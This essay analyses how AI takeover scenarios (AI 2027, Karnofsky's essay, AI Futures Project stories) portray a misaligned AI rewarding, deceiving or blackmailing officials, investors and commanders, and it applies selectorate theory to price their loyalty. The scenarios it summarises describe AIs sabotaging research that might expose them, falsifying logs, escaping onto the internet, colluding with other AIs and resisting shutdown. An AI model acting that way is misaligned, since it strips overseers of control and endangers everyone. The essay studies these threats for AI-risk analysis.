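# Rewarding elites and security forces in accounts of AI takeover

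## What the claim says and the terms it uses

An AI takeover is an event or series of events in which one or more AI systems gain control that people can no longer take back. Accounts of how this might happen often feature new weapons, hacking or a sudden jump in the AI's abilities. Some also describe a quieter process, in which the AI makes itself valuable to people who could stop it, such as officials who permit its use, executives of the company that built it, investors who pay for its computers and commanders whose forces depend on it.

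The central claim in these accounts is that an AI too weak to overpower people needs those who could halt it to stand aside, but does not need people's enthusiasm. If only a few dozen or a few hundred people could halt it, the AI can direct benefits to them and largely ignore everyone else. The reasoning comes from the study of human rulers, many of whom have kept power by rewarding a small circle. Selectorate theory, from political science, is a formal version of this reasoning. Whether it also applies to an AI depends on several distinctions that ordinary speech blurs.

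### Misaligned AI and takeover

A misaligned AI is an AI system whose goals differ from those its developers intended. The word "goals" here does not imply consciousness. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls it a common misconception that a misaligned system must be conscious to pose a threat, since training can produce complex strategic behaviour whether or not the system strategises consciously.

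*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) summarizes a longer argument that a misaligned system capable of disempowering people has good reason to do so, because it would help the system achieve its own ends. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) adds that people would probably use whatever power they hold to disable or correct a misaligned system, which gives the system a motive to weaken them. Both steps can be disputed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes Rose Hadshar's 2023 review of the evidence, in which she found it hard to be very confident either that misaligned power-seeking poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. The claim about rewarding elites assumes that the system wants control and concerns only how it would get it.

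Writers also disagree about what counts as a takeover. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) uses the word only for the full disempowerment of humanity, and notes that an AI might want something smaller, such as escaping onto the internet for more freedom and resources. Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay *AI could defeat all of us combined* uses a stricter definition of "defeat", in which people are dead, enslaved or forcibly contained, and excludes subtle manipulation. The philosopher Adam Bales has a wider scheme, which *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarises. His scheme includes domination, where AI systems actively exercise power over people; incapacitation, where they undermine people's power to get what is worth having; and disenfranchisement, where they play the key role in deciding humanity's future.

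If a government's ministers no longer refuse an AI anything, that might already count as disenfranchisement, though nobody in the government has been defeated in Karnofsky's sense. If takeover is defined by irreversibility, an AI with rich and grateful patrons has not taken over while those patrons can still change their minds.

### Sudden and phased takeover

In older accounts, the AI seizes control quickly, usually after a leap in capability. In a phased takeover, it gains access, authority and resources in stages, and no single gain is decisive. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compares this with how Hitler and Putin first gained power through democratic processes and then removed checks and balances step by step.

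A phased takeover is easy to confuse with what recent writing calls gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence piece by piece as AI spreads through society. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticises the writing on gradual disempowerment, contrasts it with conventional stories of rapid seizure. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) distinguishes cases by speed and also by whether the loss of control is active, meaning the AI undermines human control by its own behaviour, or passive, meaning people stop exercising oversight. A phased takeover is slow and active, whereas gradual disempowerment can be entirely passive, with no AI working towards it. Rewards aimed at chosen people belong to the active case, because the AI has to choose whom to reward. Elites can also profit from AI without any design on its part, and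 the two may look much the same from outside.

A slow takeover can also become a sudden one. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, observes that an AI that had gradually acquired a great deal of power could at some point find a way to become far more powerful. In that case, it would need to keep rewarding elites and security forces only until then.

### Why the question arises only while people can switch the AI off

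An AI that no one can stop has no need to reward people for tolerating it. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models this idea. In the model, a misaligned and acquisitive superintelligence (an AI stronger than humans) chooses between trading with people and stealing from them, and it cooperates when humanity can credibly punish misbehaviour. The paper then weakens humanity's position in stages, and human welfare falls at each stage.

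Bargaining theory gives the same result. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) uses Nash's solution, which picks the agreement that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. Each side's gain is measured from its "disagreement point", which is what it would have with no deal. Suppose an AI and the people it depends on have 100 units to divide, and either would have nothing without the other. Nash's solution gives each side 50. If the AI could secure 80 on its own, only 20 would be left to bargain over, and the people would get 10. If the AI could secure all 100, they would get nothing. People's share depends on what they supply, such as labour and chips, and on the losses they can impose, and both give them less bargaining power as the AI becomes able to do without them.

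The claim also has a lower limit, because an AI that controls no resources and does nothing useful has little to offer, and its owners can easily replace it. The claim therefore applies only while the AI can reward people and is still weak enough to need to do so. In AI 2027, a forecast written as a story, the AI is in this position when an open coup looks too risky because humans could probably still "pull the plug".

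Wide deployment of AI may end the period in which human acquiescence matters, without any dramatic event. Christiano, in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, imagines AI systems that run factories and data centres, write most code, do most of the monitoring of other AIs, and would fight a war if one came. He thinks these systems would quite likely succeed if they all wanted to disempower humanity, and he expects the same to be true in his optimistic futures, where they do not want to. In this scenario, human acquiescence matters while people are deciding whether to hand over the monitoring and the data centres, but no longer matters once AI systems run them.

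Both economic models treat humanity as a single party, and the claim about elites depends on dropping that simplification. In practice, some people would order a data centre switched off and others would carry out the order. A veto player is a person or body whose refusal can halt a course of action, in this case the AI's operation or expansion. If the AI can satisfy the veto players separately, the sanction that protects everyone in the model may never be imposed, even though humanity's combined strength has not changed.

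### What the AI needs, and what it might give

Acquiescence means not resisting when one could. It is weaker than support, which means doing something to help, and is usually easier to obtain. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions where the plotters could prevent other forces from intervening. Those plotters needed support from a few units but only acquiescence from the rest of the army. Acquiescence to an AI could be even more passive, since a commander or executive would only have to keep approving what he approved the year before.

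A selective reward, which economists call a private good, is a benefit that the giver can provide to chosen people and withhold from others. A public good, such as clean air, reaches everyone whether or not they supported the provider. Selective rewards are stronger incentives mostly because fewer people share them. A billion dollars comes to ten million dollars each when divided among 100 people, but only ten dollars each among 100 million. An official deciding whether to suspend an AI would care far more about losing ten million dollars than about losing ten.

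Whether the AI can withhold the benefit also matters. If an AI's medical discoveries are available to everybody, an official who votes against expanding the AI's role still gets the medicine. A seat on a board or early access to a better system can go only to officials who voted in favour.

In the rival account, the AI, or the economy built on it, makes nearly everyone better off, not just elites and security forces, and politicians have no reason to interfere because the public is content. An AI might even have selfish reasons to do this. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* describes a stage in which the AI limits what it takes, to humanity's great benefit, because less productive people leave less for it to take. Prosperity for all would also reach people whom selective rewards miss, such as voters and workers whose strikes could still do damage.

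One story can include both selective rewards and general prosperity. In AI 2027, the AI trades favours among politicians, and later most people live on a luxurious basic income. Accounts disagree about which benefit protects the AI from opposition. If it is selective rewards, public anger will not stop the AI as long as elites and security forces remain content. A recession or a wave of job losses could undo an arrangement that depends on general prosperity, however well the AI has treated its powerful supporters.

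### Persuasion, blackmail and deception

Payment changes what a person gains by standing aside, while persuasion changes what the person believes or cares about. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that an AI much cleverer than people might talk them into leaving it plugged in, and *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* cites the romantic attachment that many users feel towards chatbots such as Replika as an early example of persuasive capability. Blackmail, like payment, appeals to a person's interests, but it does so by threatening a loss. An AI could look for such leverage by stealing sensitive information. Deception hides the fact that there is anything to stop. Christiano's examples range from flattering the people who evaluate an AI's work, to falsifying logs to conceal errors, to tampering with a server so that later investigators cannot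 see what happened.

These means give people different incentives once they have cooperated. Someone who profits from the AI wants the arrangement to last and may defend it without being asked. A blackmail victim wants it to end and may go to the police as soon as that looks safer than obeying. An official who believed a lie has little stake in the arrangement and can turn against the AI when the truth comes out, if it can still be shut down.

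In practice an AI would combine these means, and the claim is hardest to apply when payment is mixed with deception. Suppose an executive's shares triple in value because of an AI that he sincerely thinks is safe. He has received a selective reward, but it would be odd to say that the AI bought his cooperation, since he might have approved every step for a modest salary. To say that the reward made him go along, we would need reason to think that he would have looked harder at the warnings if he had owned no shares. Stories rarely include evidence of this, and it is seldom easy to find in real cases.

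### An AI acting for itself, or a person using one

Much of the evidence on how to win over generals and ministers is about people who wanted power for themselves, as is a good part of the writing on AI and political power. Forethought examines how a head of state, a military official or the head of an AI company could use AI in a coup. "Coup" usually means an illegal attempt by people inside the state to remove the sitting executive, but Forethought uses the word more broadly, to include a sitting president using loyal AI systems to escape legal limits.

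The report starts from the premise that even dictators rely on others. Armies need soldiers, governments need civil servants and economies need workers, so power stays spread out to some degree. AI systems loyal to one person could replace all of them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) similarly argues that automating the state could reduce how much human consent anyone needs to seize or consolidate power. This reasoning applies fairly directly to a misaligned AI, which would not need to win over a human for any post filled by itself or a system that cooperates with it.

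Other parts apply less well to an AI. A general who joins a human plotter can guess what the plotter will want next year from his career, his friends, his known appetites and what such men have wanted before. Nobody has a comparable record for an AI in power. The remedies differ as well. *Misalignment or misuse?* presents the two dangers as a dilemma: a misaligned system may disempower humanity, while a fully aligned one gives its power to the people it obeys, and plausibly no human can be trusted with that much.

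The two cases can also overlap. Forethought considers a plotter who uses AI systems without knowing that they are deceptively misaligned. The coup might succeed for a time, until the AI systems seize power themselves. Until then, the coup would look like an ordinary human-led conspiracy to the officers who stood aside.

### What would have to be true

A misaligned AI can use selective rewards to take over only if several conditions hold at once. One is that there are few veto players, meaning people who can each halt the takeover by refusing the AI's offer. If each has a 95 per cent chance of accepting and they decide independently, ten people will all accept about 60 per cent of the time, and a hundred will all accept less than one per cent of the time. A committee that decides by majority is easier to win over, since the AI doesn't need the minority to accept.

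The AI must also control, or be able to direct, enough resources to deliver the rewards. How much is enough depends on what the recipient thinks he is giving up. An official may want very little for an approval he thinks is routine. If he understands that it could lead to takeover, he knows he is risking his own future along with everyone else's, and it isn't clear that any reward would be enough.

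What he demands in return then depends on whether he believes the promise. An AI that needs him today may not need him in two years, and he can work this out. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a promise is not believed because whoever made it will later gain by breaking it. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, argues that people keep promises partly because of emotions that an AI would have no reason to share. Human plotters who command AI face a similar problem. Forethought points out that a coup leader could afterwards replace even his closest allies with loyal machines. Whether the recipient believes the promise matters less if the AI rewards him in advance, or if he does not know what he is helping to bring about.

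Finally, the arrangement must either avoid exposure or survive it. Each additional recipient is another person who could reveal it. But much of what an AI could give, such as rising share prices, contracts and good advice, is legal and public, and would hardly look scandalous until people learned what the AI was after. Whether they could still do anything about it would depend on how much of the police, the armed forces and the electricity supply people still ran.

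## How published takeover stories reward officials, investors and armed forces

Writers of detailed AI takeover stories have to decide which people let the takeover happen and what, if anything, those people get in return. Most of the stories that deal with this closely come from one group, the AI Futures Project, so their agreement is not independent evidence. Their differences are more useful, because the AI turns to different people depending on who can shut it down in each story.

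### Karnofsky's human allies

Holden Karnofsky sketched an earlier version in 2022, in an appendix to his Cold Takes essay. The AIs he imagines don't need to be smarter than people, because there are so many of them. He estimates that a company that had just trained a human-level system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year. Most of their servers would be in a few places, which people could attack or switch off, so the AIs want land and computers of their own and recruit people who can hold these for them.

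Karnofsky lists manipulation, deception, blackmail and other threats as ways AIs could recruit people. He also includes genuine promises, such as telling people that the AIs will probably end up in charge and will then treat their helpers better. A helper might also receive valuable inventions or instructions for making money. In return, the helper would rent servers and acquire property. The authorities would find the danger hard to detect because a human would officially own everything.

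These helpers could be almost anyone. Karnofsky mentions threats when he discusses political leaders and the heads of companies that run many AIs. He comes closest to describing a reward for a powerful body when he briefly suggests that the AIs might make a deal with some government to defend a piece of territory. The rewards in his essay mostly go to people outside the elite, in exchange for active help and not just acquiescence.

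### Access, favours and weapons in AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), the AI influences powerful people directly. The takeover happens in the "race" ending, one of the story's two endings. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, has built a misaligned AI called Agent-4. After a newspaper publishes a leaked memo about signs of the misalignment, the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company and government representatives. Some OpenBrain researchers ask the committee to stop using Agent-4. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that the leading Chinese company is only two months behind. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using it.

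Agent-4 has not paid any of the six who form the majority. It has sabotaged research that might expose it, and it has become hard to replace because it runs much of OpenBrain's daily work and its cybersecurity. Fear of China also influences the vote. Two changed votes would have reversed the result, and the story's other ending, in which humans stay in control, branches off at this decision. The most important choice in the plot therefore depends on deception and rivalry between states.

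The rewards come afterwards. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests, and Agent-5 gradually gains influence over the government and the economy.

| When | Who benefits or suffers | What they get | What the AI gains | Means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2027 | Oversight Committee | Impressive prototypes and the prospect of beating China | More autonomy in business, lobbying and defence research | Persuasion and deception |
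| December 2027 | Leading members of Congress, Cabinet-level officials, military leaders | Direct access to Agent-5 | Their trust, and knowledge of what the government is doing | Payment in kind |
| December 2027 | Politicians with projects of their own | Help from other politicians | Cooperation with its agenda | Payment through traded favours |
| December 2027 | An official who keeps resisting | Possibly blackmail | Compliance | Threat |
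| 2028 | Military leadership | A promise of weapons to match China's | Deployment throughout the armed forces and arms industry | Persuasion, backed by payment in kind |
| 2028 | Investors and workers in special economic zones | Investment opportunities, high salaries and shares | Factories that turn out a million robots a month | Payment |
| 2029 | Early investors | Fortunes of over a trillion dollars | Easy agreement to new zones around the world | Payment |
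| 2028–2029 | The public | Well-managed job losses, new medicines, a luxurious basic income | Little resistance | Public goods |

Access to Agent-5 comes close to a standard example of a selective reward. Access is expensive and restricted, and most people who have it use Agent-5 for hours every day. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare losing it to working without a laptop and being abandoned by your best friend. It is less clear that Agent-5 decides who has access, and it never cuts anyone off in the story. It does control the quality of its advice, which it subtly skews in its own favour.

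An AI that owns very little could still reward people by arranging favours between them. In AI 2027, Agent-5 tells one politician what a certain senator wants and suggests that she might support the politician's plans in return for help getting it. The senator gets her wish from other humans, so the AI only has to know what each person wants and bring them together.

The military's reward is harder to classify. Agent-5 convinces American commanders that China is using AI to build terrifying drones, missiles and interceptors, and promises to deliver weapons that can resist them within a few months. The commanders put aside their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop. Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing, so both countries arm, which makes each side's warnings more accurate. The commanders get a way to do their jobs in a race they think they could lose, but none of them grows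 rich from it, and national defence is the usual textbook example of a public good. The story covers only the "top brass" and doesn't describe how junior officers, ordinary soldiers or the police react.

### Most of the money comes too late to matter

In AI 2027, Kokotajlo and colleagues write that December 2027 was probably the last month when humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future. By then Agent-5 has given powerful people advice, help with their political projects and the prospect of victory over China. Special economic zones, where the government waives red tape for AI-run factories, appear in 2028, and trillionaires appear in 2029. If the date is right, investors received the largest rewards in the story after they had lost the ability to stop the AI.

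The AIs still have a reason to keep people happy. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs arrange for a joint successor, Consensus-1, to replace them both. People believe it will serve both countries, but it serves the two misaligned AIs. Consensus-1 waits before acting against humans because it grows stronger with time and wants to be as certain of success as possible. In early 2030 it still asks permission to build factories in populated areas, and gets it easily because trillions of dollars are at stake and the AIs have captured government and the media. A few months later it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, including investors and commanders. The rewards in these last years make the AI's expansion smoother and safer, but the outcome no longer depends on them.

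The public matters more to the plot than the list of favoured people suggests. In July 2027, 60 per cent of Americans disapprove of OpenBrain and 25 per cent approve. That autumn China offers large concessions in exchange for a pause, and most Americans favour talks. OpenBrain's leaders tell the President that it makes no sense to stop while winning, and he agrees. For a few weeks the story matches the claim about elites exactly, because the AI's position depends on a handful of people and the majority does not get its way.

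The public's anger does not last. From 2028 government policy, on Agent-5's advice, is so generous to people who lose their jobs that they are happy to be replaced. By 2029 most diseases have cures and poverty has ended. The story therefore doesn't show whether contented elites could have protected the AI from a public that stayed angry. The main text of the race ending also covers 2028 without describing that year's presidential election, which would have been an obvious occasion to show this.

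### Whether an ordinary lobbyist could do it

Kokotajlo and colleagues write that their plot would make sense even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, though in the story it is far better than the best lobbyists. Their plot therefore doesn't depend on an AI being able to talk anyone into anything, an ability that many people doubt and that makes them doubt takeover stories.

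In *AI 2027*, it is plausible that Agent-5 could persuade officials, because it only has to defend a belief that many important people already hold: that OpenBrain's AI is safe enough to use. The Oversight Committee has already voted to continue, nothing bad has visibly happened since, and China is close behind. Officials also have voters, jobs and the opposition party to worry about. A competent human lobbyist can often succeed when a decision has already gone his way and he only needs to stop people from reopening it.

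But the comparison covers only Agent-5's political skill. Unlike a typical lobbyist, Agent-5 designed the system meant to monitor it and has its client's internal messages to study. It can also advise every senior official at once and give better advice than any human expert. With these advantages, someone of average charm would be an extraordinary lobbyist. The political half of the plot may not require superhuman persuasion, but the rest requires extensive technical deception. If the monitoring had worked, the officials who enjoyed Agent-5's help would have had strong reasons to switch it off.

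### An AI looks for patrons abroad

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) makes two main changes to AI 2027. Two American rivals are only a month behind OpenBrain, and Agent-4 fights back when people discover it is misaligned. A rival company's AI, Elara-3, helps test Agent-4, and the President orders OpenBrain to shut it down. By then Agent-4 has let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and has formed an alliance with China's leading AI, later called Deep-2. It then releases itself on the internet, so any government with enough computers can run it, and contacts political leaders in several dozen countries.

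The AI begins its message to the leaders by falsely claiming that the United States shut it down for refusing to be a tool of American dominance. It warns that America will soon build a superintelligence and turn every other country into a client state. It offers military technology to prevent this, along with help for problems at home, and assures the leaders that they can monitor it and shut it down. For leaders who are open to temptation, it ends by mentioning that they could also use it for personal and political gain.

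The United States makes a rival offer, setting aside 15 per cent of its AI computing power for governments that accept its terms. Those governments would get access to a powerful version of Elara-3 and, in exchange, would let American inspectors search their large data centres for Agent-4. The closest allies can also have seats, with limited votes, on the committee that oversees American AI. The United States threatens countries that harbour Agent-4 with trade restrictions and the expulsion of their diplomats.

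All of the closest allies and a number of other states accept Washington's offer of computing power. More than a dozen, including Russia, Iran, Brazil, India and Pakistan, refuse and cautiously begin to use Agent-4 for low-stakes tasks. They refuse because the offer would leave them reliant on Washington, whereas they believe a copy of Agent-4 on their own machines would be theirs. The story contains no mention of a leader accepting for private wealth.

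In the race ending of AI 2027, nobody competes with Agent-5's offers. When a government can offer something comparable, the AI's potential patrons can compare terms, and here many of them choose the human side. The American offer combines payment with threats, much as an AI's might. Some governments fear the United States more than they fear the AI, which weakens the offer in a way that money could hardly fix.

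Agent-4 then creates more demand for its services by secretly strengthening hackers, terrorists and criminal groups. Governments that let it into their police work and cyberdefence see crime fall sharply. This resembles a protection racket, except that the governments do not know that Agent-4 is behind the threat. As international tension rises, many states put Agent-4 in charge of targeting for drones and cruise missiles. Where they refuse, it breaks into whatever military software it can reach.

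Even so, the AIs Agent-4 and Deep-2 put their chance of a successful takeover at only 10 per cent. After an Iranian drone attack on an American company's data centre fails to start a wider war, they negotiate with Elara-3 instead. Under the deal, Deep-2 will get half of outer space and Agent-4 a quarter, while Elara-3 looks after the last quarter for the United States and its allies. Agent-4 and Deep-2 tell their host governments about the accompanying arms-control treaty but not about the division of space.

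The hosts suffer for this later. Over the following decades, the Chinese Communist Party and other authoritarian regimes fall, realising too late that their AIs have betrayed them. The story leaves out what happens to elected governments such as Brazil's and India's, beyond countries joining a world government led by the United States. Agent-4 can betray its patrons without defeating them, because it gets what it wants from someone else and leaves them unprotected.

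### The same methods with a human in charge

The AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* describes a takeover by OpenBrain's chief executive, whose AIs really are loyal to him. The scenario assumes that developers can give an AI the goals they intend, but that other people cannot reliably check what those goals are.

The chief executive begins with an AI that never refuses a request and that nobody monitors. To make later systems secretly loyal to him, the AI needs access to certain databases and some of the company's monitoring switched off. He gets both from a few submissive employees by telling them he is investigating insider threats. They receive nothing in return and do not know what they have done. The AI Futures Project also considers a larger plot that includes senior staff, which would leave fewer possible whistleblowers, but notes that powerful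 AIs may largely remove the need for human allies.

Other powerful people get the appearance of influence. Members of the Oversight Committee think about taking more power for themselves, but the AI dissuades them by exaggerating the risks, and they settle for the partial control they believe they have. When the government merges the rival AI projects into OpenBrain's, it can present this as a partnership, and the heads of the other companies think they share power. The chief executive gives up very little in these arrangements, but they last only as long as the deception.

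Real rewards also help the chief executive gain power. The AI helps every ambitious person who uses it, but it helps his allies more and sabotages his rivals at important moments. After a friend of his wins the presidency in 2028, the chief executive gradually replaces the President's advisers with people loyal to himself. Other countries receive medical and technical advances and some of the resources from space, which makes them more willing to accept that whoever reaches a place in space first can claim it. The AI also promotes favourable stories about the chief executive on social media, and a personality cult grows around him.

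An official might well prefer the misaligned AI to the chief executive as a patron, at least for a while. In AI 2027, the AIs leave politicians and managers in their posts for show, and nobody is replaced by a favourite. The chief executive has friends who want jobs and rivals he distrusts, so he has to disappoint some people. But most people in his story live on in peace and prosperity, while nearly everyone in AI 2027 dies.

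The AI Futures Project says the chief executive, like the unwitting plotter in Forethought's report, might be serving a misaligned AI. He would then be another member of the elite whom the AI had rewarded, in his case with control of the world for as long as he remained useful to it.

### No story relies on rewards to elites alone

AI 2027 comes closest. Without the restricted access and the traded favours, Agent-5 would probably have won trust more slowly, but the committee would still have voted to continue and China would still have been close behind. If Agent-5 had not deceived officials, they would have learned that it was working against them, and it is hard to see why they would have kept using it. In the story about competing AIs, more than a dozen states would have their reason to refuse American terms even if the hint of personal gain were removed. Karnofsky's AIs could still use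 threats, hacking and their enormous numbers without offering rewards. The chief executive succeeds mainly because nobody can detect his AIs' hidden loyalties.

Rewards are good at discouraging people from reopening a settled question. By mid-2028 in AI 2027, the authorities almost always accept Agent-5's recommendations. An official who depends on it every day has a motive not to look too closely at warnings from the few people who say it is gathering power. This is an inference. Kokotajlo and colleagues instead write that the critics fail because people remember that earlier warnings about AI-enabled bioweapons, mass disinformation and stock market crashes never came true, and so discount the new ones.

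Almost none of the people who benefit understand what they are helping to bring about. Agent-5's users think they have an excellent assistant, and the foreign leaders think they can shut the AI down. The exception is Karnofsky's essay, where some of the AIs' human allies hear that the AIs expect to end up in charge. The other stories show how an AI might get people to go along with it when they think it is a useful tool. We learn much less from them about whether anyone would accept a reward knowing that humanity could lose control as a result.

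### What a scenario can and cannot test

A story can be detailed and persuasive without being likely. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the AI Futures Project recommends scenarios mainly for finding faults in a plan. A writer who has to say what happens next will notice steps that contradict each other, or people who fail to act on their incentives for no apparent reason. In one of its own scenarios, the group wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development. It realised that much of the technology needed to check compliance did not exist, so it added a programme to develop it earlier in the story.

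AI 2027 does not show how rewards would win over declared opponents of AI. In October 2027 many legislators, especially in the opposition party, say that stopping AI is their top priority. European leaders, India, Israel, Russia and China all call for a pause. By December the most powerful members of Congress can talk to Agent-5 directly, and most people with that access spend hours on it every day. Selective rewards might have won over the critics among them, but the story does not explain why they changed their minds. The foreign governments also do very little to back up their demand for a pause. Foreign governments respond more forcefully in the 2026 story, where several countries threaten to bomb American data centres and Iran attacks one.

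*Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, one reader's analysis of Karnofsky's essay, questions whether people would know how to manage hundreds of millions of AI workers who arrived within about a year, or would find them useful outside certain sectors. These doubts matter for any story in which AIs earn the money they hand out. The reader still thinks that a takeover is plausible and that it does not depend on having so many AI workers.

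Repairing a plot makes it more coherent, but a coherent plot can still be improbable. If a takeover needs five separate steps, and each has a 70 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, all five will happen only about one time in six. Readers tend to miss this because each added detail makes events easier to picture, and people judge easily imagined events to be more likely. The AI Futures Project lists this effect among the dangers of its own method, along with growing more confident while still being confused about parts the writer glossed over.

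Writers also choose some plot turns for convenience. In a note to the story about competing AIs, the author says that the treaty could have held or collapsed into a world war, and that it was hard to say which was more likely. The author let it hold largely because that version was easier to work out.

For these reasons, planners usually compare several scenarios. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* recommends this method alongside forecasting, because neither AI experts nor forecasting methods reliably predict how AI will develop. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) contains five scenarios, which officials can use to test their assumptions and find policies that work in different futures.

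Probabilities can't be taken from the stories themselves, and people who accept the same plot can still disagree widely about how likely it is. Members of the AI Futures Project were asked, in effect, how likely a chief executive is to use AI to become dictator if AI does not take over first. Their guesses ranged from 2 to 20 per cent.

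## Selectorate theory and the price of essential supporters

The takeover stories show AIs rewarding officials and commanders, but not how much the rewards must be worth or what happens when someone else makes a better offer. Selectorate theory addresses both questions for human rulers. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002) set out the mathematical model in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*. A year later, the four political scientists expanded it into a book, *The Logic of Political Survival*.

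### A leader, a challenger and a budget

Selectorate theory describes every political system with two numbers. S is the size of the selectorate, the people who have a formal part in choosing the leader. W is the size of the winning coalition, the members of the selectorate whose support the leader must keep to stay in power. In a mass democracy the selectorate is the electorate, and the voting rules determine W. In a one-party state the selectorate may be the members of the party, while the winning coalition is a small group of powerful people. In a monarchy both numbers are small.

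The model is an infinitely repeated game. In each round the leader has a budget, R. She names a coalition, spends part of the budget on public goods for everyone and part on private goods for the coalition, and keeps what is left. A challenger then names his own coalition, which must include at least one of her supporters, and makes a rival offer. He gets nothing if he loses, so he is willing to offer the whole budget. Members of the selectorate choose between the two, the winner pays what he or she offered, and the next round begins.

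The leader falls only if fewer than W members of her coalition stay with her and at least W people in the challenger's coalition choose him. Discontent alone doesn't remove her, because her opponents also have to agree on a successor.

Each member of the selectorate also has some "affinity" for each candidate, which covers anything from friendship to shared ideology. Everyone knows who is close to the present leader, but nobody, including the challenger, knows who is close to the challenger until he takes office. He then chooses his permanent coalition based on these affinities and may leave out people who helped him into power.

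### Why small coalitions receive private goods

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues explain the choice between public and private goods with an example. A leader has $1,000, which would buy a public good worth $20 to each person in the country. If she needs only ten supporters, she can give them $100 each instead, which they will prefer, but a hundred supporters would get only $10 each and would prefer the public good. The two options are worth the same to each supporter if she needs 50.

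Most real policies mix public and private goods. An army defends everyone, but a leader can award its contracts through public bidding or give them to friends who overcharge. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also cite Robert Bates's work on farm policy in Africa, where many governments bought crops at a fixed price, usually below the world price, and then offered farmers cheap loans, seed and fertiliser. Governments could direct these subsidies to loyal farmers, whereas a higher crop price would have helped every farmer.

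### Why a supporter turns down a better offer

The challenger can always offer more today because he promises to spend everything and the leader doesn't, but he can't guarantee a defector later payments. Once in power, he will need W supporters from a selectorate of S people, and as far as anyone can tell beforehand, each person's chance of being among them is W/S. A supporter who defects therefore gets one large payment and then, most likely, nothing, while one who stays with the leader gets a smaller payment in every round.

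The lower W/S is, the more a supporter risks by defecting and the less the leader has to pay him. Leaders therefore do best with a small coalition and a large selectorate, which Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues compare to autocracy with universal suffrage and rigged elections. Nearly anyone could in principle join the coalition, so each member is easy to replace.

Supporters prefer a small selectorate, but whether they want a larger winning coalition (W) depends on its current size. Adding members to a very small coalition dilutes everyone's share, so a king and his court agree on keeping the court small. Past a certain size, members gain from further growth because it improves their chance of a place in the next coalition and forces the leader to spend more on all of them. The court may then want reform that the king still does not.

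### What loyalty costs

In a simplified version of the model, this reasoning gives a price for essential supporters. This version assumes that there are only private goods, a supporter values two dollars exactly twice as much as one, and affinity is too weak to matter. Let d be the value today of a dollar promised for the next round. If d is 0.9, a dollar next round is worth 90 cents today.

The leader pays each supporter z per round. Someone who stays gets z in this round and every later one, which is worth z/(1 − d) in total. Someone who defects gets an equal share of the challenger's whole budget, R/W, and afterwards has a W/S chance of receiving z in each round. The leader pays just enough to make the two equal:

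z = (R/W) × (1 − d) / (1 − d × W/S)

She therefore spends the fraction (1 − d) / (1 − d × W/S) of her budget on the whole coalition. The table shows the result for a leader who has $100 million per round and always needs ten supporters, so only the number of possible replacements changes.

| Selectorate (S) | W/S | Pay per supporter, d = 0.9 | Share of budget, d = 0.9 | Share of budget, d = 0.5 |
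|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | $1.01 million | 10% | 50% |
| 100 | 0.1 | $1.10 million | 11% | 53% |
| 20 | 0.5 | $1.82 million | 18% | 67% |

In every row, the challenger offers each supporter $10 million up front. With a selectorate of 1,000, the leader can beat that offer with about a tenth of the money, because a defector would have only a one in a hundred chance of receiving anything afterwards. With a selectorate of 20, a defector would have an even chance, so the leader must pay the same ten people 80 per cent more than she would with a selectorate of 1,000.

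In this version of the model, a small coalition is cheap only if many other people could replace its members. Ten supporters out of 20 cost the same share of the budget as 500 out of 1,000.

The last column shows how much the price depends on patience. Supporters who care mostly about the present are expensive, because the leader's only advantage is what she will pay them later. Patient supporters let her keep more for herself. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues point out that this reverses a common view in political science, that patience helps people cooperate.

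### Six votes in a committee of ten

The formula can be tried on the Oversight Committee in AI 2027, which votes 6–4 to keep using the AI. With W/S at 0.6 and d at 0.9, it gives supporters 22 per cent of the budget, more than double the share for supporters who are easily replaced.

But the formula is valid only while W is no more than half of S + 1, which for a committee of ten means five members at most. If a challenger needs six votes out of ten, the leader can block him by keeping the support of five members, which Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call a blocking equilibrium. The challenger still has to divide his budget among six people, while she pays only five, so the cost falls to about 15 per cent.

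The closer figure depends on what happens when the committee fails to agree. If the AI keeps running until six members vote to stop it, five friendly members are enough. If it stops unless six members vote to continue, it needs six, and the lower figure doesn't apply. The rule for tied votes can therefore affect the price as much as the members' greed does.

### Tests of the theory, and a mistake in them

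Nobody can observe W and S directly for most countries, so Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors estimated them from existing ratings of political institutions. Their measure of W had five possible values and their measure of S had three. In the 2003 book they compared these measures with taxation, public spending, economic growth, health, education and corruption in many countries, and found that large coalitions were associated with better results almost everywhere.

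Democracies have large coalitions, so the results in *The Logic of Political Survival* might have come from something else about democracy, such as a free press. The book tried to control for this, but Clarke and Stone (2008) showed in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* that its method counted whatever democracy and coalition size had in common as an effect of coalition size. Before adding democracy to the regression, the book removed from the democracy measure everything that coalition size could predict. Clarke and Stone proved that this gives the same estimate for coalition size as leaving democracy out altogether.

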